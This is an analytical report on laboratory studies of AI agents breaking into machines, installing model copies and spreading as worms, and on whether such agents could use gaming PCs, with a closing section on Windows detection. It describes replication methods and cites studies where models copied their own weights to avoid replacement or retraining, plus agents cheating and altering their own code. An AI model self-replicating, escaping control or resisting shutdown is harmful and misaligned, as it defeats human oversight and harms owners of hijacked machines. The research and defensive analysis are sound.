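An agent that copies itself to another machine has to find the machine, gain control of it, move a model's parameters there, install the software that runs the model, and start the new copy. Early tests treated these steps separately or left some out.

In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues released RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that cover obtaining resources, copying a model's parameters out of a protected system, setting the model up on new hardware and keeping it running there. They tested five leading models and found that none yet posed a credible threat, but that models were improving quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, where a task counted as solved if any of ten tries worked. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds on 7 percent of tries at a task has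 about a 52 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes another test from 2025, by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters made a working copy of itself in 70 percent of attempts. The researchers had given it access to the target machine, so it did not have to break in.

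### Breaking in and installing a copy

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, published a study testing whether a model could both break into another machine and copy itself there. They also tested whether the copy could then do the same to another machine. Each run used two isolated environments that stood in for separate machines. The agent worked from one, and the other hosted a small website with a security flaw. The researchers told the agent to break into the second machine and install a working model there, then left it alone. They counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests.

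The Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude models could not, because outsiders can use them only through Anthropic's servers, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters, instead.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Gained full control of the target | Made a working copy | Working copies as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) | 6% |
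| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 25 | 4 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) | 27% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never made a working copy. GPT-5.4 made one in 12 of the 36 runs in which it cooperated, the same 33 percent as the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B. But GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it succeeded in only 15 percent of all its runs.

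With a few dozen runs per model, a gap of ten percentage points could easily be chance. The rise from 2 successes with Opus 4 to 29 with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released nine months later, is far too large for that. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in every run, so the improvement came in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 transferred the parameters in 8 of its 36 runs and had a working model at the end of 2. Opus 4.6 transferred them in every run in which it had control. The headline result therefore mainly measures progress at installing AI software on an unfamiliar machine. Programmers want models that can do this, so developers are unlikely to stop improving this ability. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since released stronger models, which would probably do better on the same targets.

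When an agent based on Opus 4.6 installs Qwen, its successor is weaker than it is. To test how such a successor would perform, Air and colleagues restarted successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B and gave them new targets. Excluding refusals, the copies succeeded in 9 percent of runs at the second step and 6 percent at the third. If each copy had only one try, all three steps would succeed about once in 900 attempts, but a real copy could keep trying or attack several machines.

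The researchers also ran one chain outside the simulated setting, on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine with a single instruction. It copied itself to the second machine, that copy copied itself to the third, and the next did the same to the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, after which the researchers stopped the experiment. This shows that a chain can work between real machines on the internet, but one chain is not enough to estimate a success rate.

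The researchers deliberately made the targets easy. Each website had one simple flaw and no defences, and it stored the login details for the machine it ran on, which real websites rarely do. The researchers also gave the agent the target's address. They think, but did not test, that the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding machines that have a suitable graphics processor and that the agent can reach and break into.

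The cybersecurity experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubted that the study described an immediate threat. They expected that transferring hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would attract attention. One of them, Watkins, added that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too much hardware to replicate itself.

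Watkins's objection is strongest for the largest models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some may have more than 5 trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, a model that size would need 2,500 GB, more than the combined memory of a hundred 24 GB gaming cards. The objection is weaker for Qwen3.6-27B, which takes up about 54 GB uncompressed and was capable enough to do the whole job.

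### Spreading through a mixed network

A worm is malware that copies itself between machines without human help. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, could exploit only flaws chosen in advance, so fixing those flaws stopped it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026), a study led from the University of Toronto, tested whether an AI model could drive a worm that works out a different attack for each machine.

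The researchers used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on one data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory. They built software around it that kept track of what the agent had learned, gave it relevant technical guidance, and handled some routine work. Their isolated network had 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and connected devices. Each machine had at least one planted weakness of a kind common in real networks. In each of 15 runs, the researchers released the worm and left it alone for seven days.

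On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator-level control of 23.1 machines and started copies of itself on 20.4. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. Guan and colleagues report that the worm took over 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70 percent. Their figure matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses. Their figure for the share of machines with copies, 61.8 percent, is correct.

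The worm gained control in 44 percent of attempts. When it failed, the model had usually chosen a sensible attack but made mistakes in the code. Other copies then tried the same machine again, and over a week these retries made up for many of the failures. Once the worm had control, it started a copy 88 percent of the time.

The Claude models in the Palisade study had the opposite problem. They broke in almost every time, but the older versions then failed at installation. The results differ largely because each team made a different step easier. Air and colleagues chose simple targets but left the agent to work out the installation. Guan and colleagues set a wider range of targets and gave the agent ready-made tools for installing copies after it had struggled without them. Neither study therefore shows which step would be the main obstacle for an agent on the open internet.

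The copies that spread to 20.4 machines in the main runs also contained only the agent's software, without a model. Of the 33 machines, 28 had no graphics processor, so copies on them had to send their requests to a model running elsewhere. Even for the other five, the researchers supplied the inference from a shared pool of processors, because they had only 30 and wanted to run several networks at once.

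The team tested the missing part separately, on machines with their own graphics processors. The worm installed the model, got it running and started a new agent in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 percent). Only this smaller test counts as self-replication in the strict sense.

In his newsletter *Import AI 467*, Clark calls the worm "a persistent, self-sufficient virus". The main experiment doesn't fully support that description, because the researchers provided the computing power and left out features that would make the worm hard to detect or remove. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the worm spread faster. The separate test makes self-sufficiency plausible, but nobody has run the whole system for a week on only the processors it captured.

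A further test added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. With access to published information about the flaws, the agent gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A small model's outdated knowledge is therefore little protection, and owners who wait weeks to install security updates would be at more risk from such a worm.

As in the Palisade study, conditions favoured the attacker. Every machine had a weakness, and none had antivirus software or other active defences. The agent was also worse at raising its privileges on Windows than on Linux. This is relevant to gaming PCs because most of them run Windows, but the Windows machines in the test network ran server editions, which players rarely have.

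### Running on cheap devices

The Palisade and Toronto teams ran their models on costly processors. If self-copying agents needed such hardware, defenders would know where to look for them. Large models generally run in data centres, where, as Nolan notes, their developers can monitor them and shut them down. Nobody has a comparable way to shut down a small model running on thousands of household devices.

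*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), published by two Anthropic researchers on 12 October 2026, describes experiments with such models. In the result most relevant to gaming PCs, a model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tried. The hardware included a Mac, a small Nvidia development board and an RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). The model, Qwen3.5-9B, was installing a different model of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B, rather than copying itself, but a model that can install Llama can probably install another small model too.

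For a second experiment, the researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes, each with 4 GB of memory, for about $55 apiece. No single box could hold Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, so they split it across all 15 themselves, without an agent. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second.

At that speed, a 500-token answer takes 21 minutes. An agent that needed 100,000 tokens to find and infect its next victims would take about three days. Zhou and Freeman likewise expect a worm of this kind to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling over days. If that number doubled every three days without interruption, the worm would take about nine weeks to spread from one device to 2 million.

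Kimwolf, the botnet that spread by abusing home relay networks, has roughly 2 million devices. 华尔街见闻 reports the researchers' estimate that this many devices could run 133,000 copies of the model and produce 80,000 tokens per second, about as much as 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre processors. At the speed the researchers measured, the total would be nearer 52,000 tokens per second, so the estimate presumably assumes a faster setup. Either figure is tiny for 2 million devices. Air and colleagues put the rental price of two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, so 40 would cost $100 to $160 an hour. Such a botnet would be valuable to an agent mainly because it would be hard to switch off.

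The third experiment tested the copying itself. The researchers put eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices on a closed network and started a worm on one of them. It had to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. Among the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed all three steps. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials, and 华尔街见闻 reports that it reached seven in the other.

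Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps, but made mistakes when combining them. Leaving notes for later copies may help close this gap without better models. Nolan reports that when small models did this, success at setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes limitations that Zhou and Freeman acknowledge. The imitation devices accepted connections without a login, so the agent did not have to break in, and the researchers regard the result as an upper limit on real-world success. The model that GLM-5.2 installed on the devices had 8 billion parameters, according to 华尔街见闻. GLM-5.2 itself was too large for them and ran on a separate server. A defender could have stopped this worm by shutting down that server,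 unless one of the small models could take over, and the study found that small models could not yet do the whole job.

Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system project, accused the researchers of designing the experiment to succeed and still failing to support their headline. Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software had launched the programs, that the programs were instructed to spread, and that the targets required no login. The Dispute Index lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the work as a reminder to watch for when models become capable enough.

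Kurtzer is right that the agent did no hacking and that no small model copied itself from device to device. Zhou and Freeman do not report any such copying. They forecast that if small models keep improving at their past rate, one will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026, and small models may be able to copy themselves soon afterward. According to the Dispute Index, they call the timing a rough estimate. The Index's account, last updated on 19 October, includes no later test that confirms the forecast, and the deadline had not passed as of early December.

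To become the worm in the warning, a small model that matched GLM-5.2 would also have to break into devices that require a login and do its planning on hardware as slow as the TV boxes. The forecast doesn't cover either of these requirements.

### Whether a model would try

Air and colleagues distinguish capability, whether an AI system can replicate if it tries, from propensity, whether it tries at all. All three teams gave their agents the goal of copying or spreading, so their success rates don't show what an agent would do without that goal. Kurtzer's point about the orders to spread is therefore a good reply to anyone who cites the test as evidence that AI systems will start spreading by themselves, but it is not an objection to the test as a measure of capability.

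How much a model's propensity matters depends on who is behind the agent. A criminal who releases a worm supplies the intention and needs only a model that follows instructions. Watkins was more worried about such criminals than about AI systems roaming the internet on their own. To show that an agent would take computing power without being asked, someone would have to establish that it was inclined to do so as well as capable of it.

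The refusals in the Palisade study measure whether models obey an order to break into a server. A model might refuse the order and still break in for a goal of its own, or obey it but never think of breaking in unprompted. Refusals also varied widely with the setup, more than they would for a model with a settled objection to breaking into servers. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62 percent of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78 percent against the third.

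Air and colleagues cite other research that does address whether models tend to copy themselves. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the models tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a group of servers. Meinke and colleagues found in 2024 that leading models sometimes tried to copy their parameters elsewhere after learning of a plan to replace them. In work by Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own parameters in 35 to 80 percent of trials after extra training on documents about plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5 percent without that training.

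The researchers in these studies built situations that gave models a reason to copy themselves, so the rates don't measure how often models would do so in ordinary use. The UK's AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, although success on its replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. The agent ROME mined cryptocurrency without being asked, but its developers did not report that it copied itself.

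The Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get past a machine's security controls, although nobody had told it to change itself. The researchers therefore checked the machines directly instead of relying on the worm's logs. The worm was still pursuing the goal they had given it, so its behavior is evidence that an agent may choose unexpected means, but is little evidence of whether an agent would choose to spread on its own.

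### Consumer hardware and gaming channels

Only Anthropic's experiments reportedly used consumer hardware, and none of them combined it with a break-in.

| Test | Hardware that ran the installed model | How the agent got access |
|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues | Data-centre processors (A100 and H100) | Planted flaws in websites |
| Guan and colleagues, separate installation test | Data-centre or workstation processors | Planted weaknesses |
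| Zhou and Freeman, nine hardware types | Included a Mac and an RTX 4090 gaming card | Tested installation only |
| Zhou and Freeman, TV boxes | 15 Android TV boxes | Researchers set up the model themselves |
| Zhou and Freeman, worm test | Cloud machines imitating Android devices | Open connection without a login |

Air and colleagues write that Qwen3.6-27B "runs on consumer-grade hardware", but they ran it only on data-centre processors with 80 GB of memory. They base the claim on a rule of thumb from the research group Epoch AI that models of up to 40 billion parameters fit on a top gaming card such as the RTX 5090. This is plausible, since 27 billion parameters compressed to four bits each take up 13.5 GB. But an agent also needs memory to keep track of a long task, and compression can make a model less accurate. None of these studies tested whether the compressed model could still break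 into a machine and copy itself.

None of the three teams tested a mod, a cheat, a pirated game or an anti-cheat driver. Their agents reached each target across a network, through a flaw, a weak setting or an open connection. Most home PCs sit behind a router that blocks uninvited connections, but a player who installs a malicious mod brings the code past the router, so the results on installing a model are more relevant to gaming PCs than the results on breaking in. Even the installation results are limited evidence, because the machines with graphics processors in the Palisade and Toronto studies ran Linux rather than Windows.

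## Whether AI agents could draw computing power from gaming PCs

Since no AI agent is known to have taken computing power through gaming software, anyone who thinks it could happen has to argue from evidence about criminals, hardware and laboratory tests. The argument needs four premises:

1. Gaming channels reach many capable machines.
2. Those machines can do useful AI work.
3. Agents can do what people now do in these campaigns.
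4. An agent, or the person directing it, would choose gaming PCs over other sources of computing power.

If the first three are true, an agent could take computing power this way, but there is little reason to expect one to do so unless the fourth is also true.

### The machines that gaming channels reach

Criminals have already reached large numbers of PCs through these channels. Crackonosh infected at least 222,000 and WeedHack 116,464, but the published counts do not include the victims' hardware. The best substitute for that data is the Steam survey. In the November figures from HardverFokusz.hu, about 75 percent of surveyed PCs had 8, 12, 16 or 24 GB of graphics memory. If WeedHack's victims had the same mix of hardware, about 87,600 of them had at least 8 GB and about 2,700 had 24 GB.

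Both numbers are probably too high. *Minecraft* runs on cheap laptops, and many of its players are children who may be using whatever PC the family owns. TweakTown notes that the survey counts graphics processors built into a PC's main chip as well as separate cards. Built-in graphics use the PC's main memory, which is usually much slower than a card's own memory.

An infected PC provides no computing power while it is switched off, and very little while its owner is playing. If a PC is on for six hours a day and its owner plays for three of them, an intruder can use it for the other three, an eighth of the day. At that rate, 87,600 infected PCs would provide an average of about 11,000 working machines at a time, with more in the evening and fewer at night. Real habits vary, but a botnet of home PCs will always have far fewer machines available than its victim count suggests.

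Owners may also notice the fans speeding up while the PC appears to be doing nothing, because running a model can load the graphics card about as heavily as a game does. Few households would spot the extra electricity on a bill, since a card that draws 250 watts for three hours a day uses about 23 kilowatt-hours a month.

The more obvious sign is that a game may stutter or fail to load, because it needs the same graphics memory as the model. The miners that Microsoft described in 2026 avoided this problem by stopping when the owner came back. A program running a model could do the same, but it would have to reload several gigabytes each time it resumed, and any unfinished task would have to wait.

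### What those machines could run

A model's parameters must fit in memory before it can run at full speed. There are eight bits in a byte, so the space they need is:

$$\text{memory in GB} = \frac{\text{parameters in billions} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

Developers often publish models at 16 bits per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits cuts the model to a quarter of that size but makes it somewhat less accurate. The table applies the formula to three model sizes from the replication tests.

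| Model size | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Smallest common card that holds the 4-bit version | Surveyed PCs with that much memory or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 18 GB | 9 GB | 4.5 GB | 8 GB | 75.2% |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | 16 GB | 19.4% |
| 122 billion | 244 GB | 122 GB | 61 GB | None | Very few |

The percentages are November 2026 totals for only the four memory sizes that HardverFokusz.hu reports, so they leave out rarer sizes such as 32 GB.

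The estimated share of gaming PCs that could run the 27-billion-parameter model depends heavily on which month's survey is used. In July, 36 percent of surveyed PCs had 16 GB or more of graphics memory, according to TechRadar's *Steam survey shows GPUs with 16GB are now the most popular* (2026), and 47 percent had 8 GB or less. In August 2025, only 6.8 percent had 16 GB. Some of the increase came from Valve fixing an error that had hidden many AMD cards from the survey. Because both months' figures are in doubt, the survey supports only a rough estimate of between a fifth and a third of gaming PCs.

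Besides its parameters, a model keeps data in memory about everything it has read and written during a task. The amount per token depends on the model's design. At 100 KB per token, a session of 50,000 tokens would take up 5 GB. Added to the 13.5 GB of parameters, that is too much for a 16 GB card but would fit on a 24 GB card, which only 2.3 percent of surveyed PCs have. Many more gaming PCs could therefore run a 27-billion-parameter model for short questions than for a long break-in.

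Nearly all of these PCs lack the memory to run a model with 122 billion parameters. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB, according to AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser. A PC can keep part of a model in main memory, though this makes it run much more slowly, but most surveyed PCs have only 16 or 32 GB of main memory. Even a PC with 32 GB of main memory and a 24 GB card has 56 GB, which is 5 GB less than the parameters alone need.

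The July survey includes machines with 64 GB of graphics memory. Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* (2026) reports that their share grew by half a percentage point that month. These machines probably have built-in graphics that can use a large main memory, since no common gaming card has that much. A 61 GB model would leave almost no memory for Windows.

An intruder could in principle split a large model across several PCs, as Zhou and Freeman did with TV boxes. Six 16 GB cards could hold the parameters of the 122-billion-parameter model. Each PC would pass only a few kilobytes to the next for every token, so delay would matter more than slow uploads. If each hand-over took 30 milliseconds, six would take 180 milliseconds, which would limit a single session to five or six tokens per second, even before counting computation time. If one of the six owners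 started a game or switched off their PC, the whole model would stop.

Upload speed is a bigger obstacle to copying a model from one home to another. At 20 megabits per second, sending 4.5 GB takes half an hour, 13.5 GB takes an hour and a half, and 61 GB takes almost seven hours. This would mostly slow an agent whose parameters are secret, because anyone can download an open-weight model from public sites. An agent that needs only answers from the PC uses hardly any upload capacity, since text contains little data.

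Models that fit on a gaming PC run at a useful speed. The graphics processor normally reads all the parameters once to produce each token, so its memory speed limits how many tokens it can produce per second. Nvidia's RTX 3060, the most common card on Steam in July according to HotHardware, can read 360 GB per second. The 9-billion-parameter model's parameters take up 4.5 GB, so the card could produce at most 80 tokens per second. At half that speed, an agent could produce 100,000 tokens in about 42 minutes, compared with three days on the TV boxes.

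How useful those tokens are depends on the model. Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090 could run models as capable as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. Its data end in August 2025, and few players own an RTX 5090. The FPS Review's *Trends from the April 2026 Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) puts the card in 0.41 percent of PCs. A botnet the size of WeedHack with average hardware would include fewer than 500 of these cards.

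Small models are improving quickly. Ahmad Osman, the founder of a company that works on running AI locally, predicted in a talk at AI Engineer's 2026 conference that a single RTX 5090 will be able to run a model about as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. GLM-5.2, the large model that spread through Anthropic's imitation Android devices, would not itself fit on the card. Osman has a commercial interest in his prediction coming true.

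In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at the think tank RAND, studied how criminals could use models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. He divided past cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and faked images into units of work such as posts, emails and seconds of speech. He measured the computation each unit needed on an Nvidia V100, an old data-centre processor, then simulated each campaign under a range of assumptions. Ten V100s would have supplied more computing power than his highest estimate for any of the campaigns.

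The study is evidence that gaming PCs have enough power for some profitable crimes. It is weaker evidence that the small models would do the work well, and Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved this. He also did not simulate a malware campaign.

The closest demonstration of a model doing an intruder's work on a gaming PC is a 2025 malware prototype from the security company Dreadnode, which Clark describes in *Import AI 432*. The malware made its decisions with a small Microsoft model, Phi-3-mini, running on the infected computer, without commands from an outside server. It succeeded in its task of gaining administrator rights on that computer.

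Phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion parameters, so at 4 bits it needs only about 2 GB. The model was so weak that the prototype's author had to write special tools for it and repeatedly refine its instructions with the help of a much stronger model. The author wrote that the technique worked only on "high-end workstations (my gaming desktop)" and on new PCs with dedicated AI hardware. The prototype makes it plausible that a gaming PC could host a self-contained agent. However, it ran on the author's own machine and had one narrow task, so it does not show that such an agent could spread or keep working unnoticed on a stranger's PC.

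### Whether agents can do the work of a campaign

Besides writing code, people who run gaming malware campaigns have to attract players, get past any review, maintain the infected machines and make money from them. AI has done some of these other jobs in public cases or tests, but no agent is known to have done all of them together.

| Part of the work | Closest evidence | What nobody has shown |
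|---|---|---|
| Writing the malware | AI-written parts of a mining campaign's scripts | An agent producing a whole gaming campaign alone |
| Advertising it | AI-generated text on fake GitHub pages | An agent winning a player community's trust |
| Passing a store's or mod site's review | None | The entire step |
| Managing infected machines | An agent that ran eight clinic PCs for a criminal | Thousands of home PCs that switch on and off |
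| Installing a model | Laboratory tests | Installation on ordinary players' PCs |

Writing code is unlikely to hold agents back for long, since Trend Micro estimates that the agent in the clinic case already wrote all the code. Some campaigns also require little skill, as WeedHack's teenage customers show.

Gaining players' trust is harder to automate. Some of the most effective attacks used the accounts of established modders or real players, and a new agent would have no reputation of its own. It could publish thousands of pages and rely on a few players to believe one of them, as the people behind the fake cheats did. That approach is well suited to automation, but its success rate is unknown.

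Windows is another gap in the evidence. The Palisade and Toronto teams had their agents install models on Linux, which Judd puts at 4.2 percent, while Windows runs on 93.57 percent of the PCs in the November survey, according to HardverFokusz.hu. Strong models have probably learned enough about Windows to install AI software on it, as many hobbyists do every day. The published tests did not include the harder job of installing it on a stranger's PC with antivirus software, old drivers and a game already running.

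Refusals by AI models are also a safeguard, but they were inconsistent in both the clinic case and the Palisade study. They can hinder some operators, but a persistent one can try another model.

An agent supervised by a criminal needs to do only part of the work, because the criminal can handle a payment or supply an account. Without that help, an agent has to get every step right, or recover from its mistakes, for weeks. No public test has measured an agent on a campaign that takes weeks to build an audience.

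### What a gaming PC is worth compared with the alternatives

The tests of hardware and skill leave open why anyone would bother with players' PCs. A rough estimate of what their computing power is worth helps here. An RTX 3060 that produces 40 tokens per second for three hours a day averages 5 tokens per second over the whole day:

$$\frac{40 \times 3}{24} = 5$$

Zhou and Freeman equated 80,000 tokens per second with about 40 H100 processors, or 2,000 tokens per second for each H100. Matching one H100 would therefore take about 400 gaming PCs. An H100 rents for $2.50 to $4 an hour, or roughly $1,800 to $2,900 a month, so each PC would provide computing worth $4.60 to $7.30 a month at rental prices.

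This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. The H100 figure is for a different model, a PC that handled several requests at once would produce more, and a buyer would pay less for machines that become unavailable whenever someone starts a game. Even so, running models might be worth more than the 25 cents to $3 a month that Crackonosh's operators earned from each PC. Theft still earns more at first. If the FBI's allegations are correct, the infected Steam games brought in $27.50 per device, and running models would take four to six months to earn that much at the estimated rate.

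An intruder can steal passwords from a PC and then use the same machine for computing power. But the comparison suggests that an agent able to infect many players would often do better to steal their money and rent processors. A criminal running the campaigns in Puri's study would have even less reason to infect players, because buying processors would be easier than building a botnet. Puri notes that ten V100s sell on eBay for "mere thousands of dollars".

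| Source | Attraction | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing | Powerful processors that run all day | Costs money, and the provider can close the account |
| Exposed AI servers | A model is already installed and running | Quality varies, and the owner can close the server |
| Stolen accounts | Powerful hardware or leading models at someone else's expense | The owner may notice the bill, and the provider can cut off access |
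| Gaming PCs | Many separate owners and no rental account to close | Little memory, few spare hours and a lot of work to infect each batch |

Known cases suggest that attackers don't favor gaming PCs for AI work, but this evidence comes from companies that were watching AI servers. Many AI servers are exposed to the internet, so an attacker who only wants free answers from a model can get them more easily from those servers than by tricking players into installing a model.

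Gaming PCs, like the household devices in Zhou and Freeman's study, have an advantage when survival matters more than output, because no single company can shut them all down. An agent that expected people to try to shut it down, or a criminal who wanted a worm to outlast any server, might accept weak, unreliable machines in return for having many of them.

### METR's argument and the replies to it

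METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in 2024 that no decisive barrier would stop rogue agents from multiplying. In its scenario, capable agents outside anyone's control earn money, for instance through fraud, and spend it on processors to run more copies of themselves. They spread across many hidden groups of machines, so that the authorities can find some groups without finding the others.

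Supporters of this view add that a decent software engineer could do much of the work, and that people could buy or rent powerful processors with few identity checks. Shops around the world sell gaming cards without tracking them. This argument barely depends on infecting players' PCs with malware, because an agent with money could get the same cards and run them all day.

One reply is that large operations are easier to find, because more agents need more hardware, money and contact with outsiders, any of which can expose them. Critics think it is better to intervene when agents pay for computing than when they commit crimes to raise the money. Agents that hijacked PCs would avoid that check on payments, but each new group of victims would create more chances for someone to examine the malware.

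The history of botnets only partly supports this reply. A botnet's size may make discovery more likely, but not necessarily quick. 911 S5 ran for eight years before the authorities dismantled it, and Crackonosh spread for about three before Avast described it.

Critics also argue that rogue agents could not compete with lawful owners of processors. The estimate that 400 PCs equal one H100 strongly supports this, because the 87,600 capable PCs in a botnet like WeedHack would match the output of about 220 H100s. Clark's newsletter reports that Poolside, an AI start-up, planned a first cluster of 40,000 newer Nvidia processors. Lawful owners could also use much larger models, which a botnet of gaming PCs could barely run.

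Supporters of METR's conclusion largely accept this point. They argue that rogue agents of roughly human ability might be hard to eliminate completely, but they do not claim that these agents would control even 5 percent of the world's graphics processors, or that the ability to survive would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The dispute is partly about what counts as a serious threat. A few thousand gaming PCs could keep a small model running somewhere for a long time but be useless for competing with an AI company.

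More recent arguments have focused on other questions. In 2026, METR studied whether AI systems could start unauthorised operations, or "rogue deployments", inside the companies that develop them. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that AI systems might have a motive, because training rewards them for appearing to solve a problem by any available means, and more computing power can help with that. METR reported that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. An agent inside an AI company already works near data-centre processors, so it would have little use for a player's graphics card. Gregory Kurtzer and other critics of Anthropic's October study challenged how well it demonstrated that agents could spread, not whether they would be hard to remove once they had.

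### Verdicts for the three actors

**A criminal who uses AI as a tool** can already draw computing power from gaming PCs. McAfee reported mining malware that posed as mods and cheats and used scripts that a model apparently helped to write. No researcher has reported a criminal running AI models on players' graphics cards, and the estimate that this might pay better than mining rests on several guesses. If small models keep improving, running them would be a natural extra source of income for someone who already controls the PCs, more than a reason to start infecting them.

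An agent that someone releases to take over machines could probably use some gaming PCs, but nobody has demonstrated the whole process. Laboratory agents have broken into prepared targets, installed models and spread, and a small model has worked on its author's gaming desktop. Extending these combined results to Windows PCs in strangers' homes is an extrapolation, because the agent would also have to fool players and sometimes pass a store's review. Even for an agent that could do all this, servers would usually be better targets, because they run all day and don't need a player to install anything. The best reason for its operator to choose gaming PCs would be to make the agent hard to shut down.

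**An agent that takes computing power without being asked** is the least likely of the three to take it from players' PCs. ROME, the clearest reported case, mined cryptocurrency on processors it was already using. No published evidence shows an agent deciding on its own to deceive players so it could use their PCs, and most tasks would end long before a new mod attracted many players. The risk would be higher if the agent already distributed software to players, for example because a modder trusted it to publish updates. Players would already trust the modder, and the agent could put code on their PCs from the start, much as ESEA's developer could.

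## What monitoring on the PC and the network can detect

A program that does a stranger's computing on a gaming PC has to get onto the machine, run, use the processor or graphics card, and communicate with whoever wants the results. Each step can leave a trace, whether a criminal or an AI agent is behind it. Windows and its security products monitor most of these steps, but their makers designed this monitoring mainly to catch password theft, ransomware and cryptocurrency mining, not hidden AI models.

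### Antivirus software and behaviour monitoring

Antivirus software originally compared files with a list of known malware. This still catches a lot, because criminals reuse code, but it can't recognise programs that nobody has analysed. Behaviour monitoring catches some of these programs by tracking what they do after they start, and intervenes when one, say, inserts code into another program or starts encrypting documents.

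There is good evidence that these methods hinder criminals. In the dental-clinic case, the operator had to move his botnet because security software had begun to block its connections. Crackonosh deletes antivirus products, probably because they could detect its miner. Cheats are harder to judge with these methods, since genuine cheats behave much like malware.

Security software can detect mining even when it doesn't recognise the miner's file. Intel's processors contain a unit that counts low-level events as programs run. A miner repeats the same mathematical operations for hours, so the counts form a recognisable pattern even if the miner's code is disguised. Since 2021, Microsoft Defender Antivirus, which comes with Windows, has used an Intel detector based on these counts. The detector is on by default.

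Microsoft's *Hardware-based threat defense against increasingly complex cryptojackers* (2022) gives an example of a miner running inside Notepad. Processor use jumped to its maximum and stayed there, which is unusual for a text editor. Defender combined the processor's signals with evidence of code injected into Notepad, and blocked the miner.

In the first seven months of 2022, Defender detected miners on hundreds of thousands of devices a month. In the last week of July, it found miners that misused legitimate Windows programs on more than 200,000 devices a day. These figures cover Defender as a whole, which uses several kinds of sensor, so they don't show how much the Intel detector contributed. They also don't show how many miners went undetected. Microsoft credits the Intel detector with stopping a campaign that spread through YouTube videos about pirated software, a channel similar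 to those criminals use to reach players.

The detector works on Intel Core processors from about 2015 onwards, so a gaming PC with an AMD processor doesn't have it. A bigger limitation is that its counters don't measure the heavy work a miner or an AI model does on a separate graphics card. Intel describes the detection as based on the central processor. Microsoft also mentions a graphics processor, but only because the one built into Intel's chips does some of the detector's own calculations.

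### Security products outside the kernel

Security products for Windows have long used kernel drivers, for much the same reasons as anti-cheat software. In July 2024, a badly tested update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), the damage was so great because the product used a kernel driver. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft promised selected security companies a private preview of a way to build products that run in user mode, like ordinary applications.

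Microsoft made this platform generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026), Windows now notifies security products running in user mode of events involving files, processes, the registry (a database of Windows settings) and other system objects, and lets the products block these events. Few customers can benefit yet. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release products that use the platform before the end of 2026, and five other companies, including CrowdStrike and ESET, plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Microsoft plans a preview for its own Defender in the first quarter of 2027.

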